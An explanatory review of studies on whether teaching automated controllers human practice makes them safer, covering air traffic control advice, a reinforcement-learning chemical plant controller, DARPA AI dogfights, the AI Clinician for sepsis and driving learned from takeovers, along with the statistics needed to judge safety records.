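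Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon, in Ireland, first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Each two-minute exercise included one planned conflict between two aircraft, with other traffic around them. All the aircraft flew at the same level, so the controllers could resolve conflicts only by turning aircraft or changing their speed. Each of the four basic exercises appeared in four versions, with the map rotated and the route points renamed to disguise the repetition.

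In the fourth week the same participants came back, and the simulator suggested a solution to each conflict, which they had 15 seconds to accept or reject. They believed the suggestions came from an automated aid, but half were replays of their own earlier solutions. The rest came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently, for example by turning the other aircraft. Participants said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

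In the experiment reported in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013), air traffic controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. Based on these results, the paper called strategic conformance potentially important.

Yet the participants rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions (25%) when they thought a machine had produced them. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's web page about the follow-up project, gives 61 (23.8%), but only 64 agrees with the other totals in Westin's account.

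Traffic affected acceptance almost as much as conformance did. Participants accepted 74.6% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Busy participants may have welcomed the help, but Westin suspects that they sometimes accepted advice before fully assessing it. They had little reason to be more careful, because the researchers had told them that every suggestion would resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. A participant who accepted every suggestion without assessing it would still have resolved every planned conflict.

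The participants were also fairly new to the job, averaging two and a half years' experience, and the simulator ran at four times normal speed.

### Why people reject their own solutions

People may solve the same conflict differently on different days, they may distrust machines, or the display may not have shown them why the advice made sense. Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined these possibilities with 14 Swedish air traffic controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

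To measure consistency, the researchers gave all 14 people the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other exercises. Ten solved it the same way every time by at least one of four definitions of "the same way", but the results varied a lot with the definition. Only three people consistently chose the same aircraft and turned it right, while seven usually or always steered their chosen aircraft behind the other one, four usually or always steered it in front, and three did each twice.

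Westin later analysed the recordings from all these experiments and found the same pattern, in which people kept to a general plan but varied the direction and size of the turn. Someone who rejects a turn they made a month earlier may therefore still be following the same plan. A clone trained on exact headings would copy the least stable part of a person's method.

The participants' descriptions of their method did not match the recordings either. Seven of the 14 consistently arranged for aircraft A to pass behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody described that arrangement, and four described the opposite one.

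To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told the five experienced participants that some suggestions came from an air traffic controller and others from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, which left too few rejections to compare. Two participants reported in a questionnaire that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. On average, participants rated the suggestions attributed to a person as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same.

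The nine trainees used two versions of the display, one with more information about the surrounding aircraft. They preferred the more detailed version but accepted as much advice with the other. They accepted 14 of the 18 suggestions based on their own solutions (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 based on a colleague's (66.7%), but the difference was not significant. With so few suggestions, even an effect as large as the one at Shannon would have had only about a one-in-five chance of reaching significance, so the trainees' results neither confirm nor contradict the earlier ones.

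Westin and colleagues consider inconsistency a plausible reason for the rejections at Shannon, but their experiment did not establish it.

### From replays to models

A replay can only help with a conflict that the person has already solved. In the later MAHALO project, researchers tried to learn controllers' preferences so that a machine could apply them itself. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested this with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, and analysed the data from 32, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. This group was more experienced, averaging about 21 years in Italy and 17 in Sweden.

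Each participant first resolved six conflicts by hand, six times each. The researchers then tried to train a neural network on each person's solutions to predict, from a picture of a conflict, which aircraft that person would turn and by roughly how much. An earlier study had managed this with twelve novices, and its predictions were best for the most consistent people. This time there was too little data for the networks to learn reliably, so the researchers built a model of each person by hand from patterns in their six solutions to each conflict. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to advice meant to match their habits, but not that a machine can learn those habits.

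They compared this personal advice with two other kinds. Group advice came from a network trained on many participants' solutions. Optimised advice came from a reinforcement-learning program that used no human solutions and was trained to avoid losses of separation while keeping detours short.

Four to six weeks after the first session, participants faced two of the conflicts again, nine times each, once for every combination of the three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation. The lowest level showed only the suggested heading, and the middle level added a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict. The highest also stated in words how far apart the plan would keep the aircraft. Participants could adjust a suggestion before carrying it out.

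| Test | Advice that people agreed with most | Distance the optimised advice aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimised | 6.6 nautical miles |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference | 7.7 nautical miles |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimised | 10.7 nautical miles |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group | 10.5 nautical miles |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but only the Swedish results support this. Even in Sweden, the optimised advice did about as well as the personalised advice in conflict A. In Italy, participants rated the optimised advice for conflict A as closer to their own solution than the advice from their personal model.

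The hand-built models may be the cause. Most participants had varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it, and how much room they left, so six solutions were a poor basis for predicting what they would want next time.

#### How much room to leave

The distance between the aircraft seems to explain people's reactions better. The optimised advice was meant to keep aircraft a little more than the required 5 nautical miles apart in Italy and about twice as far apart in Sweden, where participants often adjusted the advice before accepting it.

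The researchers split the participants at each site in half by how close their usual distance was to the optimised advice's target. In Italian conflict B, with the full explanation, the median change to the advised distance was zero in the closer half and 2.6 miles in the other.

Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four tests gave 84 possible comparisons between the halves. Eleven were significant, compared with about four expected by chance. In ten of the eleven, people whose usual distance was closer to the advice responded more favourably to it. The measures overlap, so the eleven results are not independent, but they support the researchers' suggestion that each air traffic controller could adjust the distance as a setting. The setting would need a lower limit, because a controller's preference for 5.5 miles doesn't show that 5.5 miles is enough in a strong wind.

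Explanations did not increase agreement overall, and the trend was toward less agreement. This makes sense if an explanation reveals a distance that the person dislikes. A good explanation should help people reject bad advice, so designers who aim only for high acceptance may remove the most useful explanations.

### Instructors grade two machines

An air traffic controller can accept advice because it suits them, but an examiner has to decide whether the work meets professional standards. Carvell and colleagues had instructors grade two computer agents on exercises from the NATS basic course as part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

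Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, reading training materials and discussing practice runs with instructors. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of positions and levels, which an optimisation program repeatedly varies to search for a safe and efficient plan. Neither agent is a learned policy, so the trial is a better test of the examination than of any method of learning from operators.

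The instructors assessed four competencies:

- Safety means keeping aircraft apart, and includes ensured separation.
- Controlling covers the use of turns, climbs and descents to get aircraft through the sector.
- Planning means anticipating how the traffic will develop and preparing for it.
- Coordination means handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level.

Human trainees also receive grades for radio communication and for human factors, such as their attitude to training, but the researchers left these out.

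Each agent ran three half-hour exercises that the researchers had kept back for the test, as the college does with its trainees. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report, and a separate assessor decided the final grades from the reports. There is no fixed pass mark. An isolated slip does not necessarily mean failure, but repeated errors may.

| Agent and test | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
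|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Hawk's improvement shows that a written report can help developers improve a controller made of written rules. In January, three aircraft missed their agreed exit levels, and the assessor found Hawk's planning short-term. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance, and in August every aircraft left at the right level. The study describes only three assessment exercises, so the August test probably repeated the January ones, on which the developers had already read reports. Falcon did not take the August test, so nobody knows whether similar feedback would have improved it as much.

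Working like a trained person improved some of the machines' grades. Even in January, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling because instructors recognised its techniques. Falcon tended to choose a highly optimised path over the orderly, repeatable methods that instructors teach.

Neither agent let aircraft lose separation, but both failed on safety because they did not always ensure that aircraft would stay separated. The assessor noted that Hawk failed to ensure separation six times and issued one unsafe clearance, which it made safe only afterwards by turning the aircraft. The instructors could tell which clearances had worked only by luck.

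#### How far instructors agree

To check the grading, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently assess each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The correlation between two instructors' rankings (Spearman's rho) averaged 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The instructors judged agents about as consistently as they judged trainees.

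Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement, but one instructor could still easily be unusually strict or lenient about a particular run. By a standard formula, if a single grade has a reliability of 0.59, the average of seven independent grades has a reliability of about 0.91. Future trials could therefore get much more dependable results by having several instructors grade every run.

### Does agreement make people better supervisors?

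Conformance could make supervision easier. Controllers who would have solved a conflict the same way as the machine can quickly see what its suggestion is for, and the Shannon participants responded about a second faster to their own solutions. Controllers should also find it easier to take over a familiar plan if the machine fails.

But people may check familiar advice less carefully. Westin warns that personalised systems can gain trust regardless of how well they perform. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a machine's suggestions is dangerous, and the supervisor catches 90% of the dangerous ones when the machine's style is unfamiliar but only 70% when it is familiar. In every 10,000 suggestions, the supervisor would miss one dangerous suggestion from the unfamiliar machine and three from the familiar one. The familiar machine would have to make a third as many dangerous suggestions to be equally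 safe. The experiments so far can't provide the real figures, because none deliberately gave people dangerous advice.

Copying also makes a machine less useful for catching a person's mistakes. If a person and a machine each overlook one conflict in 100, for unrelated reasons, both will overlook the same conflict about once in 10,000. That rises to once in 100 if the machine overlooks exactly the conflicts the person does. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that conformance will sometimes just reproduce human errors.

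Teamwork is another reason not to tailor a machine too closely to one person. Two controllers often share responsibility for the same traffic and frequently hand it over to each other. A machine tuned to one of them might confuse the other. It may be better to teach the machine the methods that all controllers learned in training, which is closer to what the Project Bluebird instructors were looking for.

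Westin and colleagues suggest using conformance mainly when a tool is new. The machine would first recommend what each person would have done anyway, then gradually move towards better solutions as people came to trust it. But trust developed while the machine was repeating people's own solutions is not evidence of the quality of its new ones.

Before making that change, trainers could slip faulty suggestions into simulator exercises, some in each air traffic controller's usual style and some in another. If the controllers rejected most of the faulty suggestions in both styles, their acceptance of the rest would be more reassuring. If they caught fewer of the faulty ones in their own style, familiarity would be making them worse at supervising the machine.

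### Advice in live use

Air traffic controllers still separate aircraft themselves. Carvell and colleagues name ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype, as the closest thing to an automated decision-maker, but it uses heuristics instead of modern machine learning and is not yet in operation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched an AI tool for a different part of the job at three airports around Washington on 21 September 2026. The Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories system (SMART) combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, traffic and staffing, and suggests changes to routes and schedules. According to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), it is for traffic managers, who organise the overall flow of flights. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs the company that makes it, says the machine "never makes a decision".

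MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the FAA as saying that its staff review every recommendation the tool makes and that local managers can accept or decline it. Airlines can also refuse a new route.

The air traffic controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that on 10 November the agency announced an expansion to all 22 US en-route centres, without addressing the questions about testing and training.

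Early figures suggest that people usually accept the advice. Delta Air Lines, which strongly supports the system, said that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86% (Hurt, 2026, *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*). This rate doesn't show how people would treat advice on separating aircraft, because a poor choice of route is more likely to cause a delay than a collision. It also doesn't show whether the managers were right to accept those 50 or to decline the other eight. The FAA says rerouted flights have saved an average of about ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is better evidence that the accepted advice was useful, but it doesn't show what happened to the flights whose new routes people turned down.

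## Are such controllers safer in service?

Even if operators accept a machine's advice for years, that doesn't show whether teaching the machine human practice made it safer. To find out, researchers would build the same controller twice, once with the demonstrations or written rules and once without, and test both in closed loop. They would then put both versions into service for the same number of hours, in the same kind of traffic or weather or with the same kind of patients. The self-play driving study that added half an hour of human recordings did the closed-loop test in simulation. None of the cases below included both that test and the comparison in service.

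### What a clean record can prove

Serious failures are rare, so most trials end without one. Suppose a controller fails at a steady rate of λ per hour. Its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is

e^(−λn).

If a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failures in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n per hour.

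In 2022, an AI ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days (840 hours) without trouble. That is too short a period to rule out a failure rate of one every 280 hours, or about 12 days. In general, a period without failures cannot rule out a rate of about one failure in every third of its length, so even four years without a failure could not rule out one every 16 months.

The calculation also assumes that the controller stays the same throughout. If engineers change the software halfway, the earlier hours are weaker evidence about the new version. And somebody has to notice the failures, including those hidden by a lucky outcome, as instructors did with the Project Bluebird agents.

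### Two valves on a distillation column

The plant is at Yokkaichi, where a distillation column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains that operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the column's liquid level steady, to protect product quality, while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Conventional automatic controllers had not managed this, partly because rain or snow could change the temperature suddenly.

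Yokogawa, an industrial automation company, and JSR, which then owned the plant, trained a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Yokogawa (2022) describes how engineers tested it first on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then on live data, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered by hand the ones they accepted. The controller then operated the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed on.

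Human knowledge therefore shaped the controller through the reward, the limits and the review. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute that helped develop the algorithm, said in a Yokogawa announcement (2023) that building process-control knowledge into the reward makes such a controller reliable. But the AI did not copy the operators' technique. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that it moves both valves at once, which a person cannot do, and sometimes moves them in ways nobody would have thought of.

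According to Control Global, the 35-day run had no manual takeovers and produced no substandard product. Over the following year, the controller handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and maintaining the column's level took 40% less steam than under manual control. ENEOS Materials, which now owns the plant, says the system has been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

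Thirty-five days is a long run for a learned controller, and the steam saving is large. There is much less evidence on safety. The companies say that removing manual work prevents errors and reduces stress, but they don't compare the number of alarms, emergency stops or near misses before and after. These accounts all come from the companies, except Control Global's, which is an article Yokogawa sponsored. The controller has also changed since the 35-day run. According to Yokogawa's later account, a new, more stable version started in April 2022.

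Even the absence of takeovers is hard to interpret. During the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because its valve movements made them nervous. Nobody stopped it, but that may be due to what they were told on those calls as well as to how the AI behaved.

Nobody reports having run a version of the controller without the operators' contribution. The accounts also omit two useful figures, namely how many recommendations the operators rejected during the six-month review and how many of those would have caused trouble.

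### Dogfights under training rules

DARPA, the US military's research agency, relied mainly on written rules when it taught AI agents to dogfight. Its Air Combat Evolution programme flew them in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the agents taught themselves in what the programme's manager called "billions" of simulations, rather than learning from pilots' reports of past engagements.

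The safety and conduct rules limited how the aircraft could fly and required it to avoid the ground and other aircraft, follow combat training rules, and have a clear line of fire, according to a Defense Department update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024). The team trained the agents to follow these rules and tested whether they did.

DARPA (2023) reported that early flights went without major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. In September 2023, the agents flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights in the campaign. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI, but Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA also reports that the AI broke no training rules, and Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* concludes from this that the AI flew as safely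 as a human pilot.

That conclusion would need a count of how often human pilots break the same rules in similar flights. Even if all 21 flights were free of violations, the true rate could still be as high as 13% of flights. That figure also assumes that every flight tested the same controller, but Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. Quick revision is sensible when developing an aircraft, but each change makes the earlier flights weaker evidence about the current software.

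The measure has another weakness. Because the engineers trained the agents on the rules, a record without violations mainly shows that the training worked. It doesn't show that an agent trained without the rules would have been more dangerous, although that seems likely for an agent rewarded only for winning. DARPA could hardly have flown such an agent with people on board, but it could compare the two in a simulator, counting collisions and near-collisions instead of broken rules. The comparison would also show how much the rules hurt performance in combat, which outsiders can't judge from the real dogfights because the results are classified.

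### Penalising unsafe doses

Two versions of a medical system called the AI Clinician allow a more direct comparison. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat sepsis with both but have no agreed way to choose the doses. The AI Clinician learned from hospital records by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

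Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and medical literature to define four hazardous decisions:

- giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure
- giving the highest dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluids to a patient whose blood pressure and central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart) are both low
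- giving the highest dose of fluids to a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of having too much fluid already.

They then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each recorded decision that met one of these definitions, and retrained the system. They had found by trial and error that a 30-point penalty was enough to change its recommendations.

| Who chose the dose | Hazardous decisions out of 984,269 | Reduction compared with doctors |
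|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | – |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 6.6% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 11.9% |

The penalty itself removed 1,150 hazardous recommendations, or 5.7% of the original system's total. This is a small improvement, given that each hazard is defined by a simple combination of recorded measurements and a dose. A shield that checked every recommendation against the four definitions could have blocked all 18,929 that remained, although it would still have needed a better recommendation to replace each one.

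The study compares versions with and without written human knowledge, but it isn't a closed-loop test, because it covers only what each version would recommend for patients whom doctors had already treated. It also counts the same hazards that the training penalised, in the same data.

The definitions may also count some good decisions as hazardous. When blood pressure was very low, doctors gave little or no treatment 53.7% of the time, which accounts for most of their hazardous decisions. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill in other ways, and suggest that the doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. If so, part of the difference between the doctors and the AI is treatment that some patients didn't need. The retrained version did recommend low doses of vasopressors more often.

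#### Estimates from old records

To check whether the penalties had harmed performance, the researchers used the records to estimate how much reward each policy would have earned. The original AI Clinician scored 99.5, the retrained version 90 and the doctors 0. The retrained version's score had to fall somewhat because its reward included the new penalties, but the large lead over the doctors is more suspicious.

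*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) shows how such estimates can go wrong. Researchers usually divide medical records into equal intervals, often four hours long in work on sepsis, and average everything within each one. Suppose a patient's blood sugar jumps at 1 p.m. and a nurse increases the insulin at 1.10. If both fall in the interval from noon to 4 p.m., the usual method pairs the increase with the measurements taken before noon and treats the jump as a result of the insulin. In real intensive care records, this happened to more than 70% of the pairs of measurements and insulin changes that fell in the same interval.

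Frost and colleagues then trained controllers on records from 30 simulated diabetes patients and let the controllers treat those patients. Every controller trained on data averaged over four-hour intervals did worse than the policy that had produced the records. Yet estimates based on the averaged data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the controllers achieved. With the original timings, the estimates were reasonably accurate, and the two reinforcement-learning methods beat that policy.

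That policy was a program standing in for a clinician, and the simulator chose the time between decisions at random, whereas a real doctor comes back sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The error could therefore be larger or smaller in hospitals. Still, the error is a good reason not to treat a high score on old records as a forecast of how patients would do.

#### At the bedside

Very few of these systems have been tested on anything but past data. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of this kind of reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Three tested a system prospectively on people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past data.

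The AI Clinician's developers have planned tests in working hospitals. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for a study in four intensive care units, meant to confirm that the software runs reliably. A trial registry lists that study as enrolling and a second Imperial study, *AI Clinician XP2*, as not yet enrolling. Both are observational, so they could reveal technical faults or odd recommendations but would be poor tests of whether the AI improves survival.

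In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice. They asked 38 intensive care physicians to treat a mannequin in a simulated ward. Each physician saw six patients and received dosing advice that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If cases in which they asked for a senior opinion are included, the figure for dangerous recommendations rises to 92%.

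These results suggest that a doctor can be a useful safeguard, but the task was easier than it would be in practice, because the dangerous doses were extreme and a third of all the advice was dangerous. If only 2% of the advice were dangerous, as in the AI Clinician's records, the same physicians would stop about 17 of the 20 dangerous recommendations in every 1,000, along with 284 safe ones, so only one stop in 18 would be justified. Doctors who found that the machine was usually right when they overruled it might start to let more of its advice through.

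A system can also do well on average but badly in the cases where doctors most want help. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found that an AI's recommendations for 6,928 past sepsis patients were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US physicians advice on six complex decisions. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

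The physicians supplied knowledge that the AI lacked. If the AI went into use and patients did well, it might be because doctors corrected the AI. A trial would need to record the AI's advice separately from the treatment each patient received.

### Learning from a driver's takeovers

On the road, a safety driver can correct a controller while it is still learning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a vehicle this way, without a hand-written reward, on campus roads at Tianjin University in China. Whenever the driver takes over, the algorithm assigns +1 to the driver's action and −1 to the action the vehicle was about to take. It then spreads these values back to the moments before the takeover, so the vehicle learns to avoid situations in which a person would step in.

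The researchers first compared the method with others in a driving simulator. One of the other methods used the same underlying algorithm, but with no human driver and with an ordinary reward for progress, speed and avoiding collisions.

| Training method | Test trips completed | Crashes per test trip | Safety cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver takeovers | 83% | 0.31 | 32 |
| Same algorithm, hand-written reward, no driver | 77% | 0.47 | 7,440 |
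| Behavioural cloning | 0% | 0.12 | – |
| Human driver | 97% | 0.39 | 23 |

The safety cost is mostly a count of collisions. The takeovers helped most clearly during training, when the total safety cost was about 230 times lower. This is partly because the method needed only 50,000 steps instead of a million, but the safety cost per step was also about 12 times lower. The difference between the finished controllers is smaller. It is also less certain, because the researchers trained the takeover version only three times and the other version five. The two versions also had different goals, so the driver's help was not the only difference between them.

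The cloned controller had the fewest crashes but never reached its destination. A crash rate therefore means little without a measure of how much the controller drove.

On the real campus, training lasted 100,000 steps. Li and colleagues report that this took about two hours, though at ten steps a second it comes to nearly three. The driver took over often at first, and again halfway through when the team added harder scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. After 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its route alone, and it later drove a second route it had not trained on.

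This shows that a real vehicle can learn to drive a short route from takeovers in an afternoon. It provides almost no evidence about safety. Even if the last 20,000 steps passed without a takeover, they amount to only 33 minutes, which is too short to rule out a rate of one takeover every 11 minutes. No vehicle trained by another method drove the same roads for comparison.

### What fleet records mix together

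Commercial fleets drive far more miles than a single test vehicle, so their crash rates can be measured much more precisely. But a Waymo might crash less often than a human driver because it has different sensors, doesn't drink or get tired, can get help from a remote worker, or operates only where the company sends it. Waymo has also combined imitation with rewards and written rules, so even a perfect comparison with human drivers wouldn't show how much the imitation contributed.

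Estimates of the human crash rate are uncertain too. The two compared with the self-play driving policy differ by a factor of 33, so a fleet could look far safer than people by one estimate and far more dangerous by the other. A fair comparison would use the same streets, times of day and definition of a crash.

The safety of Tesla's driver-assistance software is also hard to judge because the person in the driving seat is supposed to supervise it. Its record depends on how well that person does so and on when they switch it on. A driver who uses it only on easy roads will make it look safer than it is.

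Recalls such as Tesla's removal of rolling stops and Waymo's school-bus update come closer to an experiment, because they change one behaviour and leave the rest of the car unchanged. To measure the effect, regulators would need to know how many stop signs or stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the change, but the published recall reports don't include those counts.

### A test that could settle the question

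A decisive test has to be large because it compares two small failure rates. Suppose human shaping halves the failure rate, and both versions run for the same number of hours. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly 70 failures in total. If the worse version fails once in 10,000 hours and the better one once in 20,000, each would have to run for about 450,000 hours, or more than 50 years of continuous operation.

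Warning events can shorten this. If the liquid in a distillation column strays outside its limits once in 100 hours under one controller and once in 200 under the other, about 4,500 hours each would be enough. One column could finish the test in just over a year as follows:

1. Train two controllers with the same network, simulator and reward, and add the human contribution to only one of them.
2. Test both in the simulator on situations based on past incidents, which neither has met in training.
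3. Put both behind the same shield, so that the less cautious one can run without endangering anybody.
4. Switch between them week by week in a random order, without changing either version or telling the operators which is running.
5. Count physical events, such as readings outside their limits and actions the shield had to block.

Takeovers would be a poor measure of safety here. Operators may intervene less often when a machine works as they do, so the version taught human practice could appear safer just because it looked familiar. The warning events also need some connection with real accidents. In air traffic control, experienced instructors could count clearances that failed to ensure separation, which are much more common than actual losses of separation.

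Intensive care is different because the outcome that matters, death, is common. About a fifth of people with sepsis die, according to the mannequin study's introduction. A trial would need around 6,000 patients in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 18%. That is a big trial, but it could measure survival directly. To test whether human practice makes the AI safer, it would have to assign patients at random to advice from the AI with the clinicians' safety limits or from the same AI without them. A hospital could reasonably refuse to use the AI without those limits unless a shield or a doctor blocked dangerous doses.

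The table below ranks the cases by how close they come to such a test. A "direct" test would compare the same controller with and without human shaping, in closed loop and in use.

| Case | Human contribution | Comparison | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver takeovers, simulator | Corrections while driving | Same algorithm with a hand-written reward | Fairly direct, but never in use |
| Retrained AI Clinician | Four written hazards | Same system without the penalties | Partly direct, but on past records only |
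| Yokkaichi distillation column | Reward, limits and operators' review | Earlier manual control | Indirect, and mostly about energy and quality |
| X-62A dogfights | Written flight and training rules | None | Indirect |
| Driver takeovers, campus roads | Corrections while driving | None | Indirect, with very little driving |
| Waymo and Tesla fleets | Recordings, rewards and rules in unknown proportions | Human drivers in general | Very indirect |
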